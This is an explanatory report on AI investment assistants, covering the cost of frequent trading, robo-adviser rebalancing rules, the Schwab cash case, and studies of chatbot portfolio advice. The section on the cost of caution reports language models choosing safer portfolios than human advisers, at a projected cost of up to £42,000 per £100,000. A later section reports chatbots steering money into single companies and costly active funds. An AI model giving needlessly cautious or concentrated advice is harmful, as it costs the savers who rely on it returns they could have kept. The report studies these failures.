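# AI Investment Assistants and the Pull Toward Needless Trading

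## The tools, and why doing little usually pays

AI investment assistants are software services that recommend investments to ordinary savers or trade on their behalf. Some use a questionnaire to match clients with a ready-made portfolio, some are general chatbots, and the newest can place orders in a brokerage account. For most users, the best advice is to hold a low-cost, diversified portfolio and change it rarely, so an assistant that follows this approach has nothing new to recommend in most months. The worry is that these tools will instead encourage frequent trading, promote products whose cost or payoff clients can hardly judge, and make confident price forecasts.

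### Three kinds of tool

A robo-adviser uses fixed rules to choose a portfolio based on a customer's answers to a questionnaire, then maintains it automatically. At Betterment, a long-established American robo-adviser, the customer states a goal and a time horizon, and the service buys a matching mix of funds. Software then keeps the mix close to its target without asking the customer about individual trades.

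A chatbot adviser is a large language model that answers investment questions in conversation but leaves the trade to the user. One example is Finances, a part of ChatGPT that OpenAI opened to paying American users in May and June 2026. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), users can link their bank and brokerage accounts so that the model can read their balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot change anything in the accounts. The company says that the service does not replace professional advice. It also says that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, though that figure includes budgeting as well as investing.

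A trading agent is a language model connected to an account so that it can place orders itself. In September 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood began offering these agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

Chatbots and agents differ more in what they are permitted to do than in their technology. Robinhood's agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the same companies whose chatbots answer questions about pensions and savings accounts. OpenAI also plans to let users act on their questions inside ChatGPT, for instance by applying for a credit card they have asked about. A finding about a model in conversation may therefore not hold once the same model can trade in an account.

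Estimates of how many investors use these tools depend heavily on whom a survey asks. Fidelity International, an asset manager, found that 23% of retail investors in the UK use generative AI to help with investment decisions, as International Adviser reported in June 2026. The share was 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among the over-55s. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, surveyed only people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying them. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. Neither figure measures how often people traded as a result.

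### What a portfolio costs to hold and to change

An index fund holds the securities in a published list, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500, roughly in proportion to their market value. Its manager does not try to pick winners, so research costs stay low and the fund needs to trade only when the list changes or when customers add or withdraw money.

Most index funds also provide diversification, which means spreading money over many holdings whose prices do not all move together. Suppose that every share in a market has a volatility (the usual size of its yearly swings) of 30%, and that the correlation between any two shares is 0.3. An investor who owns one share bears the full 30%. Holding 20 shares in equal amounts reduces this to about 17%, and holding 500 reduces it to about 16.5%. The remaining risk is that of the market as a whole, and adding more shares does not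 remove it. If all the shares have the same expected return, the investor cuts risk by nearly half without giving up any expected return. An index fund that covers a single industry provides much less of this benefit.

The two main costs are fees and spreads. A fee is a charge by a fund, an adviser or a broker, often a percentage of the account each year. A spread is the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a security and the lower price at which the investor can sell it at the same moment. If a share costs $50.10 to buy and sells for $49.90, someone who buys and immediately sells loses 20 cents, or 0.4%, even if the broker charges no fee. Spreads are much narrower than this on the largest American shares, but often much wider on shares of small companies and on options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a set price).

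The yearly cost of the spread is proportional to turnover, which is the value of securities bought in a year divided by the average value of the account. If turnover is 75% and each purchase and its matching sale together cost 0.4%, trading costs 0.3% of the account each year. An advisory fee of 0.9% and fund fees of 0.3% bring the total to 1.5%. Selling at a profit in a taxable account can add to this, because it often brings forward tax that the investor could have deferred.

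Such percentages look small beside a market that can move by 2% in an afternoon, but they compound. Take $100,000 invested for 20 years at a return of 6% a year before costs. If costs are 0.1% a year, the money grows at 5.9%:

$100,000 × 1.059²⁰ ≈ $314,700

If costs are 1.5% a year, it grows at 4.5%:

$100,000 × 1.045²⁰ ≈ $241,200

The difference is about $73,500, roughly a third of the cheaper portfolio's gain. It is only $1,400 in the first year and about $22,100 after ten years. A client who looks at one annual statement is unlikely to notice it.

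### The arithmetic of active investing

This comparison assumes that both portfolios earn 6% before costs. A client might reasonably pay 1.5% for advice or trading that added more than that to returns. Some clients do come out ahead this way, but investors as a group cannot.

The Stanford economist William Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, reached this result from two definitions and some addition. A passive investor holds every security in a market in the same proportions as the market itself. An active investor is anyone else. Every holding belongs to one group or the other, so the return on the whole market must be the average of the two groups' returns, weighted by how much each group owns. If passive investors own a share *w* of the market, then

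market return = *w* × passive return + (1 − *w*) × active return

Passive investors hold a copy of the market, so before costs they earn the market return. Passive and active investors together make up the market, so active investors as a group must also earn the market return before costs.

Suppose passive investors own $40 billion of a $100 billion market that rises by 8%. The market gains $8 billion, of which passive investors receive $3.2 billion. The remaining $4.8 billion goes to active investors, which is an 8% gain on their $60 billion. If one active investor did better by holding more of a rising share, other active investors must have held less of it. If passive investing costs 0.1% and active investing costs 1%, the passive group keeps 7.9% and the active group keeps 7%. This result doesn't depend on how clever investors are or how efficiently markets set prices.

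Some active managers can still beat the market after costs, as Sharpe accepted, provided that they manage a minority of the actively managed money. Professionals as a group can also beat it, but only if amateurs trail it by enough to make up the difference. That exception is little help to households that ask a chatbot for share tips, because they are amateurs. Sharpe also observed that some index funds charge as much as active managers do, which removes the cost advantage for their customers.

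The before-cost equality assumes that the market portfolio never changes, as Pedersen (2018) pointed out in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*. In practice, companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers revise their lists, so even passive investors must trade regularly. Active investors can profit by taking the other side of those trades, and Pedersen concluded that their services can be worth a positive fee in aggregate. Sharpe had allowed for this possibility in a footnote, noting that active managers may gain by supplying passive ones with liquidity at a price. The equality is therefore not quite the law of arithmetic that Sharpe presented. But these gains go to active investors as a group, and an ordinary saver has no obvious way to collect a share of them.

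### What frequent traders earned

Household records support the same conclusion. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household turned over 75% of its portfolio each year. It earned 16.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. These were boom years, so even the heaviest traders made money and may have felt successful. Over six years, $10,000 would grow to about $26,900 at the market's rate and about $19,100 at the heaviest traders' rate.

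The gap of 6.5 percentage points probably arose because active households paid heavily to trade, not because they chose bad shares. *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns* (Bonaparte and Cooper, 2010) summarises the earlier finding that frequent traders had lower returns than other households after costs but about the same returns before them. Sharpe's arithmetic gives the same pattern for active investors as a whole, and here it appears among households sorted by how much they traded.

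Why people traded so much is less settled. Barber and Odean attributed it to overconfidence, which leads investors to see profitable trades where there are none. Bonaparte and Cooper disagreed. Their model of rational households that face costs when they adjust their portfolios reproduced the observed link between trading and returns, and adding irrational traders did not improve the fit. A rational household might sell shares to keep up its spending when income drops, and accept the trading cost because it needs the money. The disagreement matters for judging an adviser because high turnover alone does not show whether the trades served a purpose, though it is a reason to check.

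The data are from the 1990s. Many American brokers have since stopped charging commissions on ordinary share trades, so 75% turnover would probably cost a household less now. Households still pay spreads and taxes, along with the costs of products that were rarer in their accounts then. The old figures are therefore a poor guide to how much frequent trading costs today, but households that trade often still pay repeatedly for trades that bring no extra return before costs.

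### When a change pays

Several common situations still call for action, and in most of them the reason is the client's own finances rather than a view about the market.

The simplest case is idle cash. Suppose a saver has $20,000 in an account that earns no interest, has a separate emergency reserve, and will not need the money for decades. Compared with holding a fund that returns 5.9% a year after costs, the saver gives up an expected $1,180 a year. The fund may well lose value in any particular year, but over decades the expected gain far exceeds the cost of one purchase.

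Paying off costly debt is an even stronger reason to sell investments, because the benefit is certain. A $5,000 credit card balance at 20% interest costs $1,000 a year, while the same sum invested at an expected 6% return would earn about $300. Selling to clear the debt is usually right unless it triggers a large tax bill or penalty.

Selling a concentrated holding is different because it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise the expected return. An employee with most of her savings in her employer's shares, for example, would lose both her salary and those savings if the company failed. Moving the money into a broad fund reduces that risk, and that is worth paying for even when the shares look promising. If the tax on the gain would be high, she might sell in stages.

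Rebalancing means returning a portfolio to its intended mix after prices have shifted it. An investor starts with $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by half while the bonds stay at the same value. Shares are now worth $90,000, or 69% of the total, so she is taking more risk than she chose. Selling $12,000 of shares and buying bonds brings shares back to 60%. That purchase is about 9% of the account, far less than the 75% that Barber and Odean's average household traded every year. Putting new savings into bonds could reduce the amount she needs to sell.

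Finally, a change in the client's life can change the right portfolio. A couple who decide to buy a house in two years should not keep the deposit in shares, whatever the outlook for the market. Retirement, divorce or the loss of a job can have just as large an effect.

Many useful actions also take place outside the portfolio. In the demonstration OpenAI published with Finances, a user asks for help saving a little more and gets a suggestion to cap spending and automatically transfer $500 a month to savings. This advice changes the user's habits and involves no trades. OpenAI chose the demonstration, so it illustrates this kind of advice but isn't evidence of how often the model gives it.

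From these cases, we can define restraint as recommending a change only when its expected benefit to the client exceeds its cost. The benefit can be a higher return after costs, a lower risk or a better fit with the client's plans. The cost includes fees, spreads and tax. An adviser can fail by recommending a change that isn't worth its cost (a needless action) or by not recommending one that is (a missed action). Suppose a client holds $100,000 in a fund that charges 1.5%, an equivalent fund charges 0.1%, and switching would bring forward $3,000 of tax. The switch would save about $1,400 a year and recover its cost in a little over two years, so a restrained adviser would recommend it to a client with a 20-year horizon.

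The test uses the word "expected" because it applies to what the adviser could know beforehand. A speculative trade may have been needless even if it doubles in value, and a crash after a purchase doesn't show that the purchase was unwise. When a client swaps one share for another because of a forecast, Sharpe's arithmetic suggests starting from the assumption that the expected gain before costs is about zero, unless there is some reason to think this client knows more than the people on the other side of the trade. On that assumption, the client should expect to lose money after costs.

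Restraint concerns whether the next change is worth making given a client's circumstances, which is a separate question from how much risk the client should bear. A 25-year-old who keeps her whole pension in a global share fund, and leaves it there through a 30% fall, takes a great deal of risk but hardly trades. Someone who switches every week between short-term government bond funds takes little risk but trades needlessly. An adviser who tells that 25-year-old to keep her pension in cash for forty years sounds prudent but makes the mistake of a missed action. How much risk a client should bear depends on her finances, aims and temperament, which the legal requirement of suitability obliges an adviser to consider.

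## Robo-advisers: trading by fixed rules

A robo-adviser sets the level of risk when the client joins, then trades mainly to keep the portfolio at that level. It does not use short-term market forecasts. Several of these services have given economists access to their account records, so there is good evidence on how clients' trading changed after they signed up.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

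Wealthfront is an American service with no human advisers. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) describes how it worked in 2015. A new client reported her age, income and liquid assets, and said what she would do in hypothetical investment decisions. Based on her answers, the software gave her one of 20 risk scores, from 0.5 to 10. Each score corresponded to one mix of ten exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange), which covered shares, bonds, property and commodities. Older and less wealthy clients had a smaller proportion in shares. Wealthfront then bought the funds without asking the client to approve each order.

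The usual method for choosing the mix is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952 and which D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, call the fundamental building block of these services. In its standard form, the software looks for the portfolio that makes this expression as large as possible:

*w*′*μ* − (*λ*/2) *w*′*Σw*

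Here *w* is the list of portfolio weights and *μ* is the list of expected returns, so *w*′*μ* is the expected return of the portfolio. The table *Σ* holds the variance of each fund (its volatility squared) and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two move together, so *w*′*Σw* is the variance of the portfolio. The number *λ* is the client's aversion to risk, estimated from the questionnaire. The weights must add up to 100%, and none can be negative, which stops the software from betting on falling prices.

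With only a share fund and cash to choose from, the best weight in shares is

(expected return on shares − return on cash) ÷ (*λ* × variance of shares)

Suppose shares are expected to return 4 percentage points a year more than cash and have a volatility of 16%, which makes their variance 0.0256. A client with *λ* = 2.5 gets 62.5% in shares. A more cautious client with *λ* = 5 gets about 31%.

These answers depend heavily on the estimates. If the expected advantage of shares rises from 4 points to 5, the first client's weight in shares rises from 62.5% to 78%. A service that re-estimated returns every month and traded to the new optimum could trade a lot even if nothing in the client's life had changed. The formula has no term for the cost of trading, so the rebalancing rule has to limit how much the service trades.

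### When the software trades

Rebalancing, a step that language models tend to neglect, is a scheduled check in a robo-adviser. The software compares each holding with its target and leaves it alone while the gap stays within a set band. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, give the rule that a French service uses. It acts if, for at least one type of fund,

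|current weight − target weight| > *τ*

where *τ* is the width of the band for that type. The service also applies the test to an overall measure of the portfolio's risk. Its bands are confidential, but clients crossed one in only 8.6% of months, or about once a year.

A client has a $100,000 portfolio with a target of 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and the software trades only when the split drifts more than 5 percentage points from that target. Shares rise by 10% while bonds stay flat. Shares now make up $66,000 of $106,000, or 62.3%, so the software does nothing. Later, shares reach 25% above their starting price and make up $75,000 of $115,000, or 65.2%. The software then sells $6,000 of shares and buys bonds, which brings shares down to $69,000, or 60%. If the switch costs 0.1% of the amount moved, the client pays $6.

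That purchase is about 5% of the account. Shares have to gain nearly 24% relative to bonds, or lose about 19%, before the rule triggers a trade in this portfolio. With a band of 1 point, a relative gain of only 4% would trigger one, so a fixed rule restrains trading only if its band is wide enough.

The method of payment helps too. Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts under $10,000 and 0.25% a year on larger ones. A client with $100,000 paid $250 whether the software placed two orders or two hundred, so extra orders earned the company nothing, whereas a broker may earn something on each one. But a fee on assets gives the provider a small incentive to keep money in the account, even when the client would be better off withdrawing it. If a client withdrew $5,000 to clear a credit card, Wealthfront lost $12.50 a year.

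Tax-loss harvesting adds trades beyond those the band triggers. The software sells a fund that has fallen below its purchase price and buys a similar one to keep the portfolio's risk about the same. The client can then set the loss against taxable gains. A client who paid $10,000 for a fund now worth $8,500 can claim a loss of $1,500, which saves $225 at a tax rate of 15%. Much of this tax is only postponed, because the client buys the replacement fund at $8,500 and would owe tax on the gain if they later sold it for $10,000.

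Automation makes it practical to harvest tax losses often. According to SmartAsset's *Wealthfront Review*, Wealthfront harvests losses on individual shares as well as whole funds, which creates many more occasions to sell. An account can therefore have high turnover even when its manager hasn't tried to predict the market. These trades are justified if the tax benefit exceeds the cost of the spreads, but they are pointless in an account whose gains aren't taxed.

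### Tools that leave the order to the client

Some services calculate a portfolio but wait for the client to act. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied one that an Indian brokerage introduced for share portfolios in July 2015. The tool loaded the client's existing shares, estimated risk from three years of daily prices and proposed new weights. It could also add up to 15 heavily traded shares that the brokerage had picked. By default, it proposed the weights with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above the safe rate, divided by volatility. The client could place all the orders with one click. The tool was free, but clients paid fees on the trades.

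The effect depended on how many stocks clients already held. Those with one or two roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients with more than ten ended up with slightly fewer. Average trading fees, a proxy for trading volume, rose by 155 rupees, or about 15%, in the month after first use. The rise was statistically clear only among clients who were already diversified, and their average performance did not improve.

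People who try such a tool may have been about to trade anyway. Users were more active than other clients, averaging 186 trades over the period against 122. To account for this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who missed a call on the same day. Fees rose by 319 rupees more in the first group, though the estimate is imprecise, with a p-value of 0.08. The comparison is also imperfect because the first group includes only people who agreed to use the tool, while some who missed the call would have refused.

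The cost of buying more shares is easy to justify for a client who holds two, but harder to justify for clients who are already diversified. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), the published version of the study, reports that the diversified clients' volatility also fell somewhat, so their extra trades may have had some value. But the phone comparison in the working paper showed no effect on volatility, and these clients paid more in fees for returns that were no better. The one-click tool seems to have led some clients to make useful trades they had neglected and encouraged others to trade needlessly.

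The French service that Bianchi and Brière studied also left the decision to the client, but its users had the opposite problem. They were employees with workplace savings plans, and many rarely looked at their investments. From August 2017, the service offered them a mix of the funds already in their plan and emailed an alert when the mix left its band. Bianchi and Brière followed subscribers until June 2021 and compared them with employees who started the questionnaire but declined to subscribe.

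Subscribers made 0.09 more changes a month, or about one more a year, compared with an average of 0.05 a month. Nearly all of the increase came from the service's recommendations, as changes clients made on their own did not rise significantly. After an alert, subscribers moved closer to their targets, while those in the comparison group who changed their portfolios tended to move further away. Rebalancing carried no transaction charge in these plans, so the extra trading cost little and was probably an improvement.

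Leaving the order to the client lowered returns only slightly. Subscribers were less likely to follow the recommendations in the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, when rebalancing would have meant buying shares. Even so, Bianchi and Brière estimate that fully automatic rebalancing would have raised returns by only about 0.025% a year, or less than €9 on the average balance of €34,811. They also found that returns rose by 2.6 percentage points a year after people subscribed, but this result is less certain because subscribers moved more money into shares and the study covers only a few years.

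### Handing over the account

Vanguard, an American fund company known for its index funds, runs a service that places trades for its clients. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, followed 55,202 clients who joined between 2015 and 2017 after managing their own investments. These clients were older and richer than most savers, with an average age of 64 and a median balance of about $408,000. Before joining, each spoke to a human adviser who explained the plan. An algorithm then checked the client's portfolio every quarter and traded if the weights had moved substantially from their targets.

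The service replaced much of what these clients held. Six months after they joined, index funds made up 81% of their mutual-fund holdings, up from 46% before. Cash fell from 19% to 2% of their portfolios. Estimated volatility fell by about 16%, while expected return fell only slightly.

Activity dropped after an initial burst. Clients averaged 5.2 transactions in the month before joining and 2.7 in the sixth month afterwards, and the average value traded fell from about $145,000 to $17,000. These averages overstate the change because people were consolidating their accounts just before they enrolled. The median client made one transaction in each of the two months. Rossi and Utkus describe their results as descriptive rather than causal, since clients chose when to join. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

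Vanguard's clients logged in more often at first, but after nearly three years they did so on 1.5 fewer days a month than before they joined. They also spent about half an hour less on the website each month. The Indian and French clients in the other two studies logged in more often once they had a tool that asked them to approve trades. The three groups differ in age, wealth and country, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of automation, but it fits the idea that having to approve trades keeps clients coming back.

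The Vanguard service cost the average client more overall, despite lower turnover. The annual cost of the client's funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but the service charged a fee of 0.30% on balances below $5 million. The total therefore rose to about 0.40%, which added about $680 a year on a $400,000 account, before any savings on trades. A client who already held a few broad index funds had less to gain from the service than one with most of her money in cash.

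For people with little money, the more basic obstacle was the minimum deposit. In July 2015 Wealthfront cut its minimum from $5,000 to $500, and Reher and Sokolinski used the sudden change to study whom the old minimum had excluded. They defined the middle class as households in the second and third fifths of the American wealth distribution, with liquid assets of roughly $1,000 to $42,000. This group's share of new clients was more than double its share of existing ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. The poorest fifth still stayed away. More than half of the earlier middle-class clients had deposited exactly $5,000, which suggests that the old minimum determined how much they put in.

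Few of the new clients used the account to speculate. By the end of the study in February 2016, 98% had kept it open and 71% had added more money. Reher and Sokolinski calculate, from a model rather than observed outcomes, that new clients gain 0.8% of lifetime consumption compared with managing their own investments. Without the better diversification, the gain would be 70% smaller. Much of the calculated benefit therefore comes from the starting portfolio, which a client needs to buy only once.

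### A conflict that needs no trades

A provider can also use the starting portfolio to profit at the client's expense without placing extra orders. Charles Schwab, a large American brokerage, advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Its portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash from March 2015 to November 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

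The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, objected to how Schwab had explained the cash. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) states that Schwab's own analysis showed the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk under most market conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports that, according to the SEC, Schwab set the level partly to make up for charging no advisory fee.

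Suppose a client with $100,000 holds 15% in cash at 0.5% interest, when short-term bonds would pay 2%. She gives up $225 a year, nearly as much as the $250 that a 0.25% fee would cost, but no statement lists it as a charge.

Band rebalancing does not prevent this. If the target for cash is 15% and rising markets shrink it to 9%, a band of 5 points makes the software sell funds to top the cash up again. The rule maintains whatever target the provider has chosen, including one that suits the provider. Turnover would still look low, because the client's loss comes from the failure to move idle cash into something better.

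In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid gains and interest, without admitting or denying the findings. In the disclosures attached to its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015 2018 Disclosures*, Charles Schwab urges customers to understand the role of cash, and how the company earns income from it, before they enrol.

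## What chatbots advise when asked how to save and invest

A robo-adviser asks every client the same questions and applies the same rules, but a chatbot's advice depends on what the user types. When people ask in ordinary words how to save and invest, recent models mostly recommend an emergency fund and then cheap, diversified funds. When asked for a list of securities, chatbots have produced more concentrated portfolios. Most of this evidence concerns new money, whereas restraint mainly concerns investments people already own.

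### Ordinary people's questions

For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. After removing vague and apparently AI-written replies, they had messages from 952 people. Most messages were short. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third of them gave a dollar amount.

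The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives, each starting at age 22 and ending by 89, in which people followed the chatbot's advice every year. At the start of each year, the simulation picked messages from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status and replaced the figures in them with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, replied in up to 200 words, with no memory of previous years' conversations. A second model converted the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment: bonds and other safe assets, diversified share funds, shares in single companies, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency. The simulation drew that year's investment returns, pay changes and job losses at random.

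In one example, a 26-year-old who earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved asks where to put money now that interest rates are falling. GPT-5.2 recommended keeping three to six months' expenses in savings, automatically investing 15–25% of pay, and putting long-term money in broad, low-cost index funds. A second model interpreted this advice as $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for diversified share funds that year. GPT-5.2's reply contained no market prediction, even though the question mentioned falling rates.

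Most of the advice was similarly plain. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Choukhmane and colleagues report that when simulated people followed this advice, more than 99% of them invested in shares. Shares averaged about 65% of their wealth, and the proportion fell after about age 45. Among the real respondents, a third owned no shares, and shares averaged about 30% of wealth.

Speculative holdings were common but small. According to the revised figures from July, about 35% of the simulated people owned shares in single companies by retirement, and about half owned gold, cryptocurrency or something similar. Each kind of holding averaged only 2–3% of its owner's wealth, so losing all of either would do limited damage.

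The 99% figure depends on people following the advice for decades. When the researchers applied one round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, share ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because the advice for people with little saved is to build an emergency fund first. Choukhmane and colleagues also stress that they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it, and real users may ignore it.

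Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results, so the pattern isn't limited to one model. What users wrote made more difference than which model they used. Messages from women, for example, led to lower allocations to shares than messages from men. To find out why, the researchers randomly added a label such as "I am a man" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. About a third of the gap came from the label and the rest from differences in what men and women had written. For single companies and other speculative assets, the whole gap came from what they had written, which suggests that these recommendations depend largely on how people ask.

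### What caution costs

King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which nine language models and 190 professional advisers chose portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. King's College London estimated that this could cost up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years.

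*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the task in detail. The clients were wealthy. One was a 45-year-old hedge-fund founder worth about £8 million, who spent far more than his salary and wanted to retire at 50. For each client, the advisers and models picked one of seven ready-made portfolios, with between 19% and 86% in shares. The models had to reply with only their choice.

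The £42,000 is the gap between two projections. Under the average human recommendation, £100,000 grows to £230,700 in 20 years, and under the most cautious model's recommendations it grows to £189,100. In the working paper, Baeckström and Matkovskyy gave each portfolio an expected return, calculated how much less the models' choices would earn each year, and compounded the difference. The published totals correspond to returns of about 4.27% and 3.24% a year:

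£100,000 × 1.0427²⁰ ≈ £230,800

£100,000 × 1.0324²⁰ ≈ £189,200

A difference of about one percentage point in annual return therefore accounts for the whole loss. The projection assumes that the client earns the same return every year, never changes portfolio and pays no fees. If the client pays the human adviser a typical 1% a year, the total under human advice falls to £190,300, almost the same as under the most cautious model. If the fee is above 1.03%, the client ends up with more money by following that model than by following the human adviser.

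The £42,000 figure is also an extreme case. In the working paper, which tested only GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, the estimated 20-year loss ranged from about 7,900 to 48,700 per 100,000, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included details about a human adviser. In the published study of nine models, some newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human choices.

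King's College London also reports that the models' caution reduced long-term volatility only slightly, but the working paper's evidence for this is weak. Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimated that moving one portfolio down the scale reduces ten-year volatility by only 0.35 percentage points. At that rate, going from 86% in shares to 19% would reduce it by about 2 points. If shares have a volatility of 16%, as in the robo-adviser example, the true reduction should be several times larger. The researchers left out covariances, so they ignored the tendency of British and foreign shares to fall together. Their one-year inputs even implied that portfolios with more shares were less volatile. A client who accepts a lower return for a safer portfolio probably gets more safety than these figures suggest.

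The human advisers are an imperfect standard too. Advisers with riskier portfolios of their own were more likely to recommend the riskiest options to clients. The advisers' average choice fell between the third and fourth portfolios, or about 49% in shares. GPT-5.2 averaged about 65% in shares in the simulated lifetimes, although for a much broader group of people, so these models are not cautious in every setting.

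The test measured how much risk the models chose. Its larger limitation as evidence about restraint is that it gave them no opportunity to recommend a needless trade. All seven options were diversified mixes, and the projection assumed that the client would hold the chosen one for 20 years.

### A request for ticker symbols

*Biased echoes*, a June 2025 paper by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, reported that chatbots made investors' portfolios riskier. The researchers wrote prompts for an imaginary investor who had $10,000, was 15, 30 or 50 years old, and wanted to take little, some or a lot of risk. Each prompt asked for a table with each investment's type, name, ticker symbol (the short code under which it trades) and dollar amount. They sent each prompt ten times to ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini, and compared the answers with a Vanguard index fund that holds shares from around the world.

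More than 93% of the money the models allocated to shares went into American companies, compared with 59% in the Vanguard fund. More than 51% of the portfolio went into actively managed funds or single companies. Up to 28% went into the three shares investors had traded most over the previous three months, compared with 9% in the Vanguard fund. The recommended funds also cost more. About 95% of the replies included a disclaimer.

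The most serious fault in these models' portfolios is the money in single companies, which adds risk without a matching gain in expected return. Some of the other measures depend on the choice of benchmark. A low-fee fund that tracks the whole American market would fail the geographical test, though it is a reasonable holding that needs little trading. Copilot put more than 46% of cautious investors' money into government bond funds, which Winder and colleagues counted as concentration in one sector. Government bonds are a normal choice for someone who wants little risk, but the Vanguard benchmark fund holds only shares.

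The age of the models explains part of the disagreement with the other studies, since ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations older than GPT-5.2. But Winder and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the same problems, with even higher costs and more concentration in a few sectors. GPT-4o's choices looked reckless in that test but timid in Baeckström and Matkovskyy's working paper, where it was one of two models tested and chose safer portfolios than the professionals did.

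The difference in requests probably explains much of this. A model choosing among seven diversified portfolios cannot recommend a single company, while one filling in a table of ticker symbols can easily list well-known companies. Fewer than 3% of people in the American survey mentioned any ticker, though its instructions were to ask about dividing savings between stocks and safer options. Both findings can also be true of the same model, because a portfolio can hold too little in shares overall and still hold the wrong ones. None of these studies gave GPT-5.2 the ticker request, so it is unclear how much newer models have improved on it.

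Rewording the request helped somewhat. When Winder and colleagues added that the investor did not want to pay management fees, ChatGPT still put more than 48% into active funds or single companies. A broader instruction to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification and active management, worked better, cutting the share of active investments by more than 32% and bringing holdings of heavily traded shares close to the benchmark. American holdings still made up about 80%. This remedy is of limited use because investors who know which mistakes to list have less need of the advice.

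### One answer decides much of the portfolio

A portfolio can look sensible without reflecting most of what the client said. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) created 1,000 fictional clients, varying their age, income, savings, debts, family circumstances, investment timeline and stated risk tolerance almost independently of one another. GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts and index funds to gold and cryptocurrency.

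To find out which details mattered, Ross and Lo trained a statistical model to predict each allocation from the client's profile. They measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions and scaled the contributions to add up to 1. If the contributions are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, up to *s*ₖ, their concentration score is

*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

The score would be 0.1 if ten details mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. GPT-4o's allocations to shares scored 0.78. Stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight and accounted for 0.77 of that score. In the largest GPT-5.4 model, risk tolerance carried 55% of the weight for shares, so the newer model relied more on the rest of the profile. Income contributed little in most of the models. Ross and Lo call this reliance on one or two details "heuristic collapse".

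Ross and Lo do not claim to know the correct portfolio for each client, and giving risk tolerance a heavy weight is not wrong in itself. They note that other researchers found the same pattern across 32 models and considered it broadly appropriate. Robo-advisers also rely on a single risk score, but Wealthfront's reflected the client's age and finances as well. The fictional clients only described themselves with a label from "conservative" to "aggressive". A 70-year-old who needs her money within five years may call herself aggressive. She is willing to take risks she can't afford, and a model that relies on the label will put too much of her money in shares.

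Access to current information only partly changed how heavily the models weighed risk tolerance. The model Ross and Lo tested almost never searched the web when searching was optional, so their instructions required the models to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. For GPT-4o, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% in decisions about cash, but only from 88% to 81% in decisions about shares. For GPT-5.4 Mini, it rose from 54% to 63% in decisions about shares.

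Searching also led all four models to spread the money over more products. Ross and Lo measured this by adding up the squares of the portfolio weights. GPT-4o's sum fell from 0.19 to 0.13, equivalent to going from about five equal holdings to nearly eight. The largest GPT-5.4 model's sum fell only from 0.17 to 0.16. At the same time, all three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios.

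Holding more products is not always better. One fund that tracks the whole stock market may contain thousands of companies, but this measure counts it as a single holding and gives it the worst possible score, 1. Someone with that fund and a savings account has less to maintain than someone with eight products, and may be just as well diversified.

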